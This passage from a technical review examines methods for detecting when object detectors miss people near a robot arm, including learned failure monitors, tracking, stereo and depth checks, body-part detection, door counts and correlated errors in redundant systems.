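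The measure cannot yet serve as an alarm for a missed person. Average precision falls for false and badly placed boxes as well as for misses, so a controller cannot use the measure to distinguish these errors. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for about 36% of the variation between images, and one of 0.3, typical in fog, for about 9%. Averaging across queries can also hide a missed person. If 299 of 300 queries score 0.01 and one on the technician scores 0.22, Conf⁻ rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0107. Conf⁻ would rise more if the scores of many queries around her rose together, as they tend to do in difficult images.

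In the workshop, the formula for Conf⁺ also divides by zero when the detector reports nothing, because there are no boxes to average. An engineer could use Conf⁻ alone, but Park and colleagues advise against relying only on the discarded boxes, because very large values of λ made the estimate much worse in fog. So the measure is weakest when the detector returns an empty list, which is the only output on which the arm runs at full speed.

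The last row of the table comes from an experiment that no working system could run, because it needs annotations. Park and colleagues used them to pair each true object with its query, so that the query on a missed object counted towards Conf⁺ however low its score. Fog then hardly changed the correlation, which stayed above 0.6, about twice what the threshold achieved. The scores in foggy images still carried the information about reliability, but recovering it required knowing which low scores belonged to real objects.

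## The view that a second network must learn the signs of a miss

A deployed detector has no annotations to show which low scores belong to real objects. Its engineers have annotations for thousands of training images, and on a second view they should use them to train a monitor. They train a network on many examples where the detector missed something and many where it did not, and the network learns which combinations of signals distinguish the two.

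This view is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance what a miss looks like. A warning threshold, an objectness map and an entropy limit each depend on such a guess. In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) checked the factors usually blamed for misses, such as occlusion, small size and objects cut off by the edge of the image. For both detectors they examined, more than 28% of the missed objects matched none of these factors. The detectors also tended to miss different objects in the same image, so a monitor has to learn the weaknesses of one specific detector.

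Training a monitor normally takes four steps:

1. Freeze the detector, so that its behaviour no longer changes.
2. Run it on annotated images that it did not train on.
3. Compare its detections with the true boxes, and label each image, region or object "missed" or "not missed".
4. Train a second network to predict that label from something that will also exist at run time, such as the image or the detector's feature maps.

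The second step matters because a detector does better on the images it was trained on. It misses fewer people in those images, and the misses may have different causes from those in deployment. The step is tempting to skip because the largest annotated collection is usually the training set.

### Signs, cars and whole frames

In *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub built an early monitor of this kind for a traffic-sign detector. They had noticed that when the detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still showed strong activity where the sign stood. Their monitor flattens one of these maps by keeping the highest value at each point, draws a box around every region of high activity, and ignores places where the detector has reported a sign. For each remaining region, it records the highest value in each of 4,640 channels, drawn from 33 feature maps. A small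 classifier then sorts the regions into missed signs and "imposters", which are active for some other reason.

On Belgian street photographs, with the monitor set to catch 80% of the missed signs, 89.97% of its alarms were correct. For a separate image classifier, trained to pick missed signs out of the detector's discarded boxes, the figure was 48.96% at the same setting. The comparison may favor the monitor, because the image classifier had to sort every discarded box while the monitor sorted only the active regions. Having more false candidates lowers the share of correct alarms even for an equally good classifier. The 80% also covers only missed signs that left an active region. If one missed sign in five left none, the monitor would catch 64% of all missed signs.

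The results in bad weather are stronger evidence for this view. At a score threshold of 0.5, the sign detector missed 25% of the Belgian signs in the original photographs, 50% with artificial rain added and 60% with artificial fog. Getting back to 25% by lowering the threshold would have meant accepting every box the detector proposed. The monitor had not been trained on rain or fog, yet at 80% recall, 89.07% of its alarms were correct in rain and 76.5% in fog. Some information in the feature maps was less affected by the weather than the scores were. It is less clear whether this holds for people, because road signs have standard shapes and colours chosen to stand out, unlike a technician in a dark jacket. Rahman and colleagues also trained the monitor on the same photographs they used to train the detector.

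Yang and colleagues built a monitor for detectors whose internals can't be accessed, such as a product bought from a supplier. The monitor receives only the image and draws boxes where it predicts the detector has missed a car. On KITTI, a standard set of street scenes, it found 88.10% of the cars that a detector called SSD had missed, and 81.95% of its boxes were correct. The monitor needs no active region to start from, so the 88.10% recall is measured over all missed cars.

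SSD, however, had trained on PASCAL VOC, a general collection of photographs, while the monitor trained on KITTI. The monitor was therefore partly a second car detector with more relevant training data. It presumably learned something about SSD's weaknesses too, because a box on a car that SSD had already found would count as an error. The paper does not test a version of SSD retrained on KITTI, which would show how much of the benefit came from the training data. Every test image also contained at least one miss, so the figures leave out false alarms on images where SSD had found everything. When Yang and colleagues added the monitor's boxes to SSD's on less familiar data, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 8.22% on nuScenes, another set of driving scenes, and by 4.84% on images from a video game.

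Other monitors judge the whole frame. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) computed Faster R-CNN's average precision for each image and labelled the worst images as failures. Their monitor takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel in the backbone's last layer, and a classifier turns these numbers into a probability of failure. They trained it on images they had kept back from the detector. For a smaller and a larger backbone respectively, it reached an AUROC of 90.2% and 84.6% on KITTI, and 82.0% and 79.5% on BDD, a more varied American driving set. At the setting they chose, it warned of only 52% to 66% of the failed frames.

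Hakan Yekta Yatbaz and colleagues then studied how best to read the activations. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (2023), they found that raw activations can mislead a monitor, and that processing them first cut the share of errors the monitor overlooked on BDD by 14%. In *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), they found that for laser-based detectors, errors are easier to detect from earlier layers than from late ones, though using the earlier layers takes more computation.

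*LFA* summarises four backbone layers and combines them with a small attention network, which learns how much weight to give each layer. With Faster R-CNN, the second layer got the most weight on KITTI and the third on BDD100K, the full version of BDD. It counts a frame as an error if the detector missed even one object, because average precision can hide a single miss.

*LFA* also tests this view directly against the previous one, using a baseline monitor trained only on the detector's output scores. On KITTI, the monitor that used internal features was clearly better, with an AUROC of 91.2% against 85.4% for DETR and 84.2% against 73.5% for Faster R-CNN. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, the figures were 80.5% against 79.8% for DETR and 71.6% against 70.1% for Faster R-CNN. Two older monitors that read only the last backbone layer did slightly worse there than the score-based one.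 The internal features therefore contain information that the scores lack, but on the harder dataset it raised AUROC by only about one point.

### The angle between two descriptions

Zimmermann and colleagues bring in knowledge from outside the detector. Their monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), pairs YOLOv8l with DINO, a network that learned to describe images without any human labels. DINO turns a whole image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that comes out similar for images with similar content. The researchers expect the two networks' descriptions of an image to agree when the detector is within its competence and to drift apart when it is not. The monitor measures the agreement in five steps:

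1. It takes three feature maps from YOLOv8l, which the detector uses for small, medium and large objects.
2. Attention layers exchange information between the maps. The monitor then adds the maps together and cuts the result into patches.
3. Further attention layers relate the patches to one another and mix in DINO's embedding.
4. One small network condenses the result to 64 numbers, a. Another condenses DINO's embedding to 64 numbers, b.
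5. The monitor computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

YOLOv8l and DINO stay frozen, and training changes only the connecting layers. It pushes s towards 1 for images in which the detector found everyone and towards −1 for images in which it missed anyone. At run time the monitor accepts an image if s is above 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, and otherwise raises an alarm.

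Zimmermann and colleagues argue that using the angle is safer because the monitor would by default reject an image the networks could not interpret. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to a right angle apart. Their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125, so 0.843 is nearly seven standard deviations from the average of zero. But the argument requires the networks to produce something like random numbers for a strange image, and trained networks seldom do.

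The angle also matters less than one might expect from the method's name. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary classifier on the same features, person recall on accepted COCO images fell only from 84.5% to 83.7%. The two descriptions are not independent either, because step 3 has already mixed DINO's embedding into the detector's side. KGFP is better understood as a trained classifier that uses two networks and expresses its output as an angle.

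The labels come from COCO. An image is "unsafe" if YOLOv8l missed at least one person in it at a score threshold of 0.5, and "safe" otherwise. The researchers took 64,115 images from COCO's training set, used 90% of them to train the monitor and the rest to choose the threshold, and tested the monitor on the same 2,693 photographs as the detector. YOLOv8l was also trained on COCO's training set, so the monitor learned from misses the detector made on its own training images. The results below come from the test images, which neither network was trained on.

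### What the accepted images contain

The main measure is person recall on accepted images, the share of people whom YOLOv8l found in the images that the monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the safe images held back for tuning. They used the same threshold to test the monitor on COCO and on six sets of unusual images from a collection called COCO-O. The last column of the table gives the best result among three novelty detectors, which measure how unusual an image is.

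| Images | No monitor | KGFP | Best novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of the six unusual sets | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The gain on COCO is large. A monitor that rejected images at random would leave recall at about 64.3%, and the novelty detectors hardly did better than that.

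The paper's conclusion goes further and claims 85% person recall on unusual images as well as ordinary ones, but its own results average 34.2% over the six unusual sets. YOLOv8l still missed four people in five in the cartoons that the monitor accepted, which is also evidence against the idea that strange images trigger an alarm by default. Rain, snow and fog are closer than cartoons to dust or glare on a workshop camera's lens, and in those conditions the monitor raised recall by 5.3 points, about a quarter of the gain on COCO.

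Even the 84.5% is difficult to judge, because Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images the monitor rejected to reach it, and a monitor can always raise this figure by rejecting more of the difficult images. The published figures do give a lower limit on the number of people in rejected images. YOLOv8l found about 6,930 of the 10,777 people in the test images. If all 6,930 were in accepted images and made up 84.5% of the people there, those images held about 8,200 people. The other 2,576, or 24% of the total, must have been in rejected images.

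That is the minimum, and it assumes that YOLOv8l found nobody in any rejected image. If it found half of the people in them, the same calculation gives about 6,300 people in rejected images, or 59% of the total. The paper also describes the gain as a 56.6% reduction in overlooked people, which is the relative fall in the miss rate on accepted images, from 35.7% to 15.5%. The people in the rejected images are still in front of the camera, and the robot has to stop or slow down for them.

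### Why novelty is a poor guide to misses

Novelty detectors are the usual way to monitor a neural network, and the three in this comparison work on YOLOv8l's feature maps. KNN measures the distance from a new image to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the training images. ViM finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of the new image's features lies outside them. GRAM records how strongly the channels vary together and raises an alarm when a value leaves the range found in training. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted all three on safe images only, so that an unsafe image would ideally differ from them enough to be detected.

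On COCO, the novelty detectors' AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than guessing, while KGFP reached 92.9%. Novelty detectors measure how unusual an image is, but an object detector can overlook a half-hidden person in an ordinary photograph of a street. In the workshop, the image with the technician behind the pedestal differs from images of the empty room by only a head and a shoulder. A Christmas tree in the corner would change the image far more without making anyone harder to detect.

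Novelty and failure go together more often when the images are strange. On the six unusual sets, average AUROC rose to 68.9% for KNN and 66.2% for ViM, but stayed at 52.4% for GRAM. KGFP reached 80.3%. In the table, at least one novelty detector beats KGFP on person recall for sketches and handmade objects.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison on COCO was uneven, because KGFP trained on labelled failures and the novelty detectors did not. They consider it fairer to compare KGFP with a classifier that trained on the same labels but used only DINO's embedding. That classifier reached a person recall of 69.1%, so DINO's embedding alone is not enough. They also claim that DINO improves on the detector's features alone, but they do not report results for a monitor trained on only YOLOv8l's features. The older monitors in driving used only the detector's features and reached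 AUROCs of up to 91%. Those results come from other images and other detectors, so they do not show how much DINO contributes, but they are a good reason to run the missing experiment.

### Missed people or crowded images

An image counts as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it, so images with more people are more likely to be unsafe. If YOLOv8l found each person independently with a probability of 0.643, its average on the test images, it would miss somebody in 36% of images with one person, 83% of those with four and 99% of those with ten. A monitor could then do well by recognising crowds, without using any sign that the detector had gone wrong.

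In a hypothetical collection where half of the images contain one person and the other half seven, the average is four, about the same as in the COCO test. A monitor that uses only the number of people would reach an AUROC of about 83% on this collection without any information about the detector. It could not distinguish a found person from a missed one in any single image.

Person recall is harder to improve this way. In the same made-up collection, rejecting all the images with seven people would leave recall at 64.3%, because a person in a crowd is as easy to find there as a person alone. So the rise from 64.3% to 84.5% is better evidence for KGFP than the AUROC of 92.9%. But real crowds contain more small and half-hidden people, whom detectors find less often, so a monitor that rejected crowds would probably also raise recall on COCO. To explain why high scores accompany failures in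 driving data, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) suggest in *TRIM* that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects there too.

Zimmermann and colleagues report no baseline based on the number of people. Such a baseline would take almost no work to add. It would count the boxes that YOLOv8l returns, perhaps including those that scored just under the threshold, and use the count as the alarm. If it came close to 92.9%, most of KGFP's performance would come from recognizing crowds. If it stayed near 70%, the monitor must have learned something more specific. A stricter test would compare only images with the same number of people.

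Rahman and colleagues ran such a baseline for their accuracy monitor of 2020. They suspected that crowded scenes cause failures, so they used the number of boxes scoring above 0.5 as a warning sign. On KITTI this gave an AUROC of 12.8% with the smaller backbone and 11.0% with the larger. Values so far below 50% mean that the count usually ranked images the wrong way round, so reversing it gives a good signal, with AUROCs of 87.2% and 89.0%. The table shows the reversed count beside two trained monitors, one of which used features from a separate network built to recognise types of place, with no access to the detector.

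| Basis of the alarm | KITTI, smaller backbone | KITTI, larger backbone | BDD, smaller backbone | BDD, larger backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes, reversed | 87.2% | 89.0% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Features of a place-recognition network | 79.9% | 82.3% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| The detector's own features | 90.2% | 84.6% | 82.0% | 79.5% |

The simple count beat the trained monitor on KITTI with the larger backbone, but trailed it by 16 to 19 points on BDD. The place-recognition network came within 2 to 10 points of the monitor in every case, so a good part of what these monitors learn seems to be about the kind of scene rather than what happens inside the detector.

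Taken at face value, the reversal also means that the failed frames on KITTI had fewer boxes. This fits the label Rahman and colleagues used, which was low average precision. A frame with few boxes may be one in which the detector missed a lot, or one with so few objects that a single error sharply lowers the score. KGFP's label counts a single miss as a failure, so more people in a frame should make a failure more likely. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues therefore doesn't show that KGFP recognises crowds. It does show that a plain box count can equal a trained monitor on one dataset and fall far behind on another, and nobody can tell which without testing it.

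The answer matters a great deal for the workshop, where most frames show nobody and most of the rest show one person. The monitor has to distinguish an empty room from a room with one missed technician. KGFP's test gives little evidence about whether it can, because the test seems to have used only the part of COCO in which every image contains at least one person. An empty image is safe by definition, since there is nobody to miss, but the published false-alarm setting does not cover it.

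### An alarm without a location

KGFP gives one number for the whole image, so an alarm does not show whether the missed person is beside the arm or behind a glass door at the far end of the hall. The label was the same in both cases, and the same for one missed person as for ten. The controller can only treat the whole room as unsafe, and an engineer who later reads the log finds the time of the alarm but no coordinates to check.

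Yang and colleagues raised this objection to image-level alarms in 2021, so their monitor draws boxes. Rahman and colleagues' sign monitor also points to a region. Locating the miss limits both monitors. The sign monitor cannot detect a miss that leaves no active region. Yang and colleagues' monitor has to solve nearly the whole detection problem again, so it may fail on the same hidden people as the detector.

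Zimmermann and colleagues leave locating missed people, and predicting how many were missed, to future work. If the camera is fixed, there is a simpler option. An engineer can crop each image to the area around the arm, label the crop unsafe only if the detector missed someone inside it, and train the monitor on these crops. Distant people then don't affect the label, and an alarm refers only to the area around the arm. She would have to collect and annotate many images from her own site, including some in which the detector misses a person near the arm, and these may be rare if the detector is tuned to the site. Running DINO beside YOLOv8l also takes much more computation. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay. They suggest checking only every few frames of a video to save time, but the frames in between would then go unmonitored.

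## The view that the check must come from outside the detector

A monitor that uses discarded scores or feature maps depends on numbers that the detector computed from the image in which it missed someone. If the detector's internal values for the kneeling technician are the same as for a bare pedestal, the monitor must give both images the same score, however well it is trained. Adding a second network such as DINO loosens this limit, but the monitor still has only one image of her.

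A third view is that engineers should therefore compare the detector's list with something else that constrains where people can be. For example, a person who stood beside the arm a tenth of a second ago is still close by, a head has a body, and three people who came in and did not leave are still in the room. If the list breaks such a constraint, the monitor raises an alarm. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) criticises monitors that only check whether the reported boxes are consistent, because those monitors ignore missing boxes. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since such a monitor can notice when a box from the previous frame disappears.

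### A track that ends in the middle of the floor

A tracker links the boxes in successive frames into tracks, ideally one per person. People don't vanish, so a track should end only at a door or at the edge of the image. A monitor can apply this rule to every frame:

1. Predict each tracked person's current position from her recent positions.
2. Match the new boxes to the predictions.
3. Check where each track without a box ended. If it ended at an exit, close it. Otherwise, raise an alarm at the predicted position.

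*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) uses disagreement over time and between the two images of a stereo camera to find misses in unlabelled driving footage. It focuses on misses partly because test drivers notice false detections without help, when the car brakes or swerves for no reason.

The rule has a large blind spot, because a person the detector has never found has no track to lose. New tracks also start late. *Designing a Roadside Sensor Infrastructure to Support Automated Driving* (2019) notes that in its simulated radar network, a tracker confirms a track only after a set number of matching detections, and the object counts as missed until then. The rule can also raise false alarms. If the coat on its hook scores 0.41 for a few seconds, then drops below the threshold, its track ends in the middle of the scene, just as a person's would if the detector lost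 them.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that a detector's errors should be consistent when its inputs are highly similar. A technician who kneels still for ten frames gives the detector nearly identical images, so if it misses her in 30% of frames overall, the chance that it misses her in all ten could stay close to 30%. If the misses were independent, that chance would be about six in a million. The paper adds that a tracker cannot "fix" a miss, though it can handle a tracked object correctly while the detector fails to find it. In the workshop, the controller could treat a lost person as present until she reappears or passes through a door.

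This would make the robot stand still for a long time whenever a track ended for a harmless reason, so engineers would like to know whether a lost person is still in view. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, address this question for cars. They worry that a car could lose a pedestrian's track "without notice". Their metric, c-flow, uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between two frames. When a pedestrian's box disappears, the method works as follows:

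1. Take the pedestrian's boxes from the last five frames. At least two must exist.
2. Extend the path of their upper left corners to the current frame, and place a hypothetical box there with the size of the last real one.
3. Compute the median horizontal flow inside the box for each frame, and fit a straight line to these medians.
4. Combine the deviations from the line with the box's change in size to get a score from 0 to 1.

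A low score means that the flow changed abruptly, which Lyssenko and colleagues treat as a sign of a miss. The score is sigmoid(Δd/ε), where Δd is the change in the box's diagonal and ε is the sum of the deviations. An ordinary sigmoid gives at least 0.5 for any ratio of zero or more, so scores near 0 must depend on how the two quantities are normalised, which the paper does not explain.

The researchers tested c-flow on 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse, a set of American driving scenes, using a RetinaNet trained on other footage. They grouped the results by time to collision. With less than two seconds left, c-flow flagged 88% of the misses and at most 1% of the correct detections at a threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged all the misses in the last second and 94% in the second before it, along with at most 2% of the correct detections. These figures used annotated boxes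 for the missed pedestrians. When the researchers replaced them with hypothetical boxes, as a car would have to, the method still caught about 97% of the misses it had caught with annotations.

The test is small, since only 17 of the tracks contained a critical error. It also compares misses with correct detections, which a monitor can already tell apart by whether there is a box. When there is no box, either the detector missed the pedestrian or the pedestrian has gone out of view. Someone who steps behind a van also changes the flow abruptly, and the test has no separate group for such cases. The results therefore don't show whether c-flow can tell a missed pedestrian from one who is out of view.

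One of the tracks shows the other limit. The detector first found the pedestrian 2.5 seconds before the possible collision and lost her again about a quarter of a second later. Until that first detection, c-flow had nothing to score. It would also have trouble when a fixed camera films a motionless technician, because there would be no flow. When Lyssenko and colleagues examined 35 correct detections with misleadingly low scores, 12 were of distant pedestrians with hardly any visible flow, 14 had inaccurate boxes and 9 involved occlusion.

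Another option is to follow the person by her appearance, without asking the detector to find her again in each frame. Such a tracker can carry on through the detector's misses, but it may drift onto the pedestal and stay there. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, offer a way to notice this with a limit on false alarms. They measure tracking quality in each frame as a number M from 0 to 1, choose a tolerance ε, and update a running total of the evidence for failure:

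Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(ε − Mₜ)), starting from X₀ = 1.

The factor λ sets how strongly a frame counts, and it must depend only on earlier frames. The alarm sounds when X reaches 1/α, which is 10 when α is 0.1. With ε at 0.5, λ at 1 and a quality of 0.1, each frame multiplies X by 1.4, so X passes 10 after seven frames. If expected quality never falls below the tolerance, the probability that X ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 0.1, the chance of a false alarm in a video is therefore at most one in ten, no matter how long the test runs.

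In the main experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed under 10% with two trackers on four video collections. The average delay ranged from about 21 to 178 frames, or 0.9 to 5.9 seconds at the collections' frame rates. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.3 to 8.9 metres in that time. The limit on false alarms applies to each test separately, so a workshop that starts 200 tracks a day could have up to 20 false alarms a day and still be within the limit.

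More seriously, these experiments measured quality by comparing the tracker's box with the true one, which isn't available when a camera is running in a workshop. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues also describe versions based on the tracker's own confidence. In one of their examples, the tracker drifted off a sheep while its peak confidence stayed high, and the test based on that confidence never raised an alarm. The mathematics guarantees few false alarms relative to the chosen signal, but it doesn't guarantee that the signal will change when the tracker fails.

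### A second view of the same moment

Comparing views avoids the need for a history. In a stereo pair, the same object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the shift in pixels is

d = f · b / Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the object. With f at 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a person four metres away shifts by 30 pixels. A monitor can run the detector on both images, move each box from the first by the expected shift, and raise an alarm if the second has no box there. This works even for someone who has just come into view, provided that the detector finds her in one of the images.

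However, cameras 12 centimetres apart produce nearly the same picture. If the technician kneels behind the pedestal, both show a head and one shoulder, so the detector will often miss her in both. A camera on the opposite wall would show her whole body, but the monitor would also need a model of the room to know which parts of the floor each camera can see. Without one, it would count every person hidden from one camera as a disagreement.

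Multi-camera trackers can conveniently record such cases. In *A Bayesian Filter for Multi-view 3D Multi-object Tracking with Occlusion Handling* (2020), each hypothesis gives every possible object a number for every camera. The number is −1 if the object does not exist, 0 if it exists but the camera has not detected it, and positive if one of the camera's detections belongs to it. The tracker can thus represent a person as present but missed, which a plain list of boxes cannot do. It also assumes that, given who is present, detections from different cameras are independent. This assumption overstates the value of a second camera when both cameras have trouble with the same person.

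Overlapping sensors can also reveal when one of them is faulty. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) tracks how often each sensor misses objects and how often it reports unexpected ones, and uses all the sensors to estimate the probability that each object exists. It then tries to identify the faulty sensor from changes in these statistics, using faults injected into two settings, a highway watched by radars and a junction watched by two lidars (laser scanners). The method is better suited to detecting a camera that has slipped on its mount than a single missed person. It also assumes that only one sensor fails at a time. If dust covers every camera in a workshop, the miss ratios measured between cameras could stay low while all of them miss the same people.

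### Objects cut out of a depth map

A monitor can also get a second opinion from the same camera by running a different kind of algorithm. Liao and colleagues take this approach in driving. Beside an ordinary 3D detector, they run ZoeDepth, a network that estimates the distance to every pixel from a single image. Their procedure then looks for nearby objects without classifying them:

1. Replace each distance by its inverse, which makes nearby edges stand out. The same jump in distance produces an edge 25 times as strong at 2 metres as at 10.
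2. Subtract the average of the inverse maps from the training scenes. This removes the road just in front of the car, which looks much the same in every scene.
3. Trace the remaining edges and draw a box around each closed outline.
4. Pair these boxes with the detector's, and compare their positions and distances.

An outline without a partner gets the worst possible values, an overlap of 0 and a distance error of 1. The monitor averages these values over all outlines in the frame and converts the averages into a risk score using fuzzy rules, which can treat conditions such as "medium overlap" as a matter of degree. If the risk score passes 0.5, the car slows down.

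Liao and colleagues first checked whether the outlines could replace annotated boxes. For objects within 20 metres in the nuScenes driving scenes, they computed the detector's average overlap in each frame against the outlines and again against the annotations. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.65, and the same comparison for distance error gave 0.72. Under stricter rules for pairing boxes, the correlations dropped to 0.46 and 0.57, because the outlines are often in roughly the right place but poorly fitted.

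In a parking simulation with rare objects and bad weather, the monitor avoided more than 80% of collisions. One object was a cow, which the car's detector had never been trained on. The depth network could place something solid in the car's path without recognising it as a cow. In the workshop, however, trolleys and crates would set off this check too, just as they would an objectness alarm. The paper reports how many true objects the outlines matched, but not how many outlines matched nothing, which an engineer would need to know to estimate false alarms. Averaging is also a problem, because one missed pedestrian among four outlines lowers an otherwise perfect average overlap only to 0.75.

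### Heads and arms without a person

A half-hidden person may be hard to recognise as a whole even when her head is in plain view. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor based on this observation. The monitor uses a second detector trained on eight body parts: head, torso, upper and lower arms, hands, upper and lower legs, and feet. If this detector finds a part that overlaps too little with every person the main detector reported, the monitor raises an alarm at that location.

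The check seems close to ideal for the technician behind the pedestal. Her head and upper arm are visible, no person box surrounds them, and the alarm includes a position. The check fails if she is completely hidden or so far away that her head covers only a few pixels. It also fails when she kneels in front of a colleague whose box covers her head, because the monitor assigns the head to him.

The paper's summary claims that body parts reduce missed people "by factors of up to 9" compared with a baseline. The baseline is the same person detector, monitored by a second person detector trained on the same images. The main detector therefore misses the same people in both systems, and only the alarms differ. Schwaiger and colleagues calculated a balance for each monitor, the number of missed people it flagged minus the number of body parts it reported where there was nobody. On COCO, with the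 Cascade R-CNN detector, the balance was 1,768 − 689 = 1,079 for body parts and 138 − 19 = 119 for the second person detector, a ratio of about 9.

That was the most favourable of six comparisons. On COCO, the ratios for two other detectors, FCOS and YOLOX, were about 6 and 2.5. Subtracting one count from the other also treats a false alarm and a missed person as equally bad, which few people would accept where someone is working beside a robot arm.

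For each monitor, the table gives the share of COCO images with a miss that it flagged, followed by its false-alarm rate on images without a miss, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Main detector | Second person detector | Separate body-part detector | One network for people and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10%, false alarms 0.7% | 44%, false alarms 6.3% | 52%, false alarms 4.5% |
| YOLOX | 20%, false alarms 1.3% | 40%, false alarms 2.7% | 45%, false alarms 3.2% |
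| Cascade R-CNN | 3%, false alarms 0.3% | 42%, false alarms 5.6% | 52%, false alarms 6.2% |

The body-part monitor caught far more misses, but it also raised more false alarms. With YOLOX, both the misses caught and the false alarms doubled. Schwaiger and colleagues set each detector's score threshold to the value that best balanced its own misses and false detections. A second person detector with a lower threshold would have caught more of the missed people and raised more false alarms, so a fair test would compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate. The body-part monitor's advantage with FCOS and Cascade R-CNN is probably too large to be explained entirely by its higher false-alarm rate.

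The last column complicates the case for an outside check. One network detects both people and body parts, so the monitor compares two outputs of the same detector. This version flagged a larger share of the images where its detector missed people than the separate body-part detector did, and with FCOS it also had a lower false-alarm rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the jointly trained network misses slightly different people. Still, the results suggest that using different labels helps a check more than using a separate network, since the second person detector was separate and performed worst.

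### The number of people who ought to be there

None of these checks can find a technician whom every camera and every network has missed from the moment she entered. A count at the door can, since it doesn't depend on what she looks like from above. The expected number of people in an area is

N = N₀ + E − X,

where N₀ is the number at the start, E the number who have since entered and X the number who have left. The monitor compares N with the number of boxes, B, and raises an alarm when B is smaller. Rules of this kind, which engineers write by hand and check against a network's output, are also known as model assertions.

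Suppose the workshop's turnstile counts three people in and nobody leaves. If the detector returns only two boxes, it must have missed one person. The monitor can't identify or locate her, but the controller can still slow the arm.

Now the detector mistakes the coat on its hook for a person and returns three boxes, two for people and one for the coat. The number matches and no alarm sounds, although the technician is still behind the pedestal. In general,

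B = N − m + f,

where m is the number of missed people and f the number of false boxes, provided that N is correct. The monitor raises an alarm only when m is greater than f, so every false box can hide one miss. An engineer can reduce the problem by counting only boxes whose track began at the door. The coat would then drop out of the count, but so would a person whom the detector first found in the middle of the room.

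The count also has to cover the same area as the camera. If the turnstile counts everyone in the hall but the camera covers only half of it, two people in the other half will set off the alarm. The alarm needs a short delay too. If the detector finds each of three people in 98% of frames, independently of the others, it finds all three in only 94%. The remaining 6% contain real misses, but most are very short, and an arm that stopped for each one would get little work done. Waiting a second before raising the alarm removes most of these stops, but it delays the alarm for the technician by a second.

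Errors at the door are harder to deal with because they accumulate. If the counter gets 0.5% of 400 daily crossings wrong, it makes two errors a day, or ten in a working week. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the count will typically be off by about three people by the end of the week. If all ten are missed entries, it will be ten too low. Resetting the count every night, once someone has confirmed that the hall is empty, keeps errors from carrying over to the next day.

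If the expected count is too high, the alarm sounds all the time and somebody investigates, but if it is too low, nothing seems wrong. A technician who follows a colleague through the turnstile on one registration, or comes in through the loading door, makes the count one too low. If the detector then misses her, the number of boxes still matches the count. A monitor that also flagged more boxes than registered people would reveal the error as soon as the detector found her, but it would flag the coat in the same way.

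Engineers can also estimate the expected number without counting people through a door. They can train a network to give the number of people in an image directly, or sum a map of expected people per square metre, such as the intensity maps used to predict emptiness. These estimates don't drift, because they are made afresh for each frame. But they again depend on the camera, so a technician whom the detector can hardly make out may also be missing from the estimate.

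### Misses in common

That worry applies to most of the checks. A second system helps only with the people whom the first one misses and the second one finds. If each misses a person with probability p, and their errors are independent, both miss her with probability p². In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), the calculation also allows for errors that occur together:

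P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

ρ is the correlation between the two systems' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always miss the same people. The table shows how the chance of a joint miss depends on ρ.

| Each system misses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

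If their errors are independent, two systems that each miss one person in a thousand will both miss the same person about once in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, this happens about 600 times in a million. For small p, the improvement over a single system is at most 1/ρ, so even a correlation of 0.01 limits it to a factor of 100. Better detectors are still subject to this limit, since the table's bottom row shows the largest ratio between the joint miss rate and the rate expected under independence.

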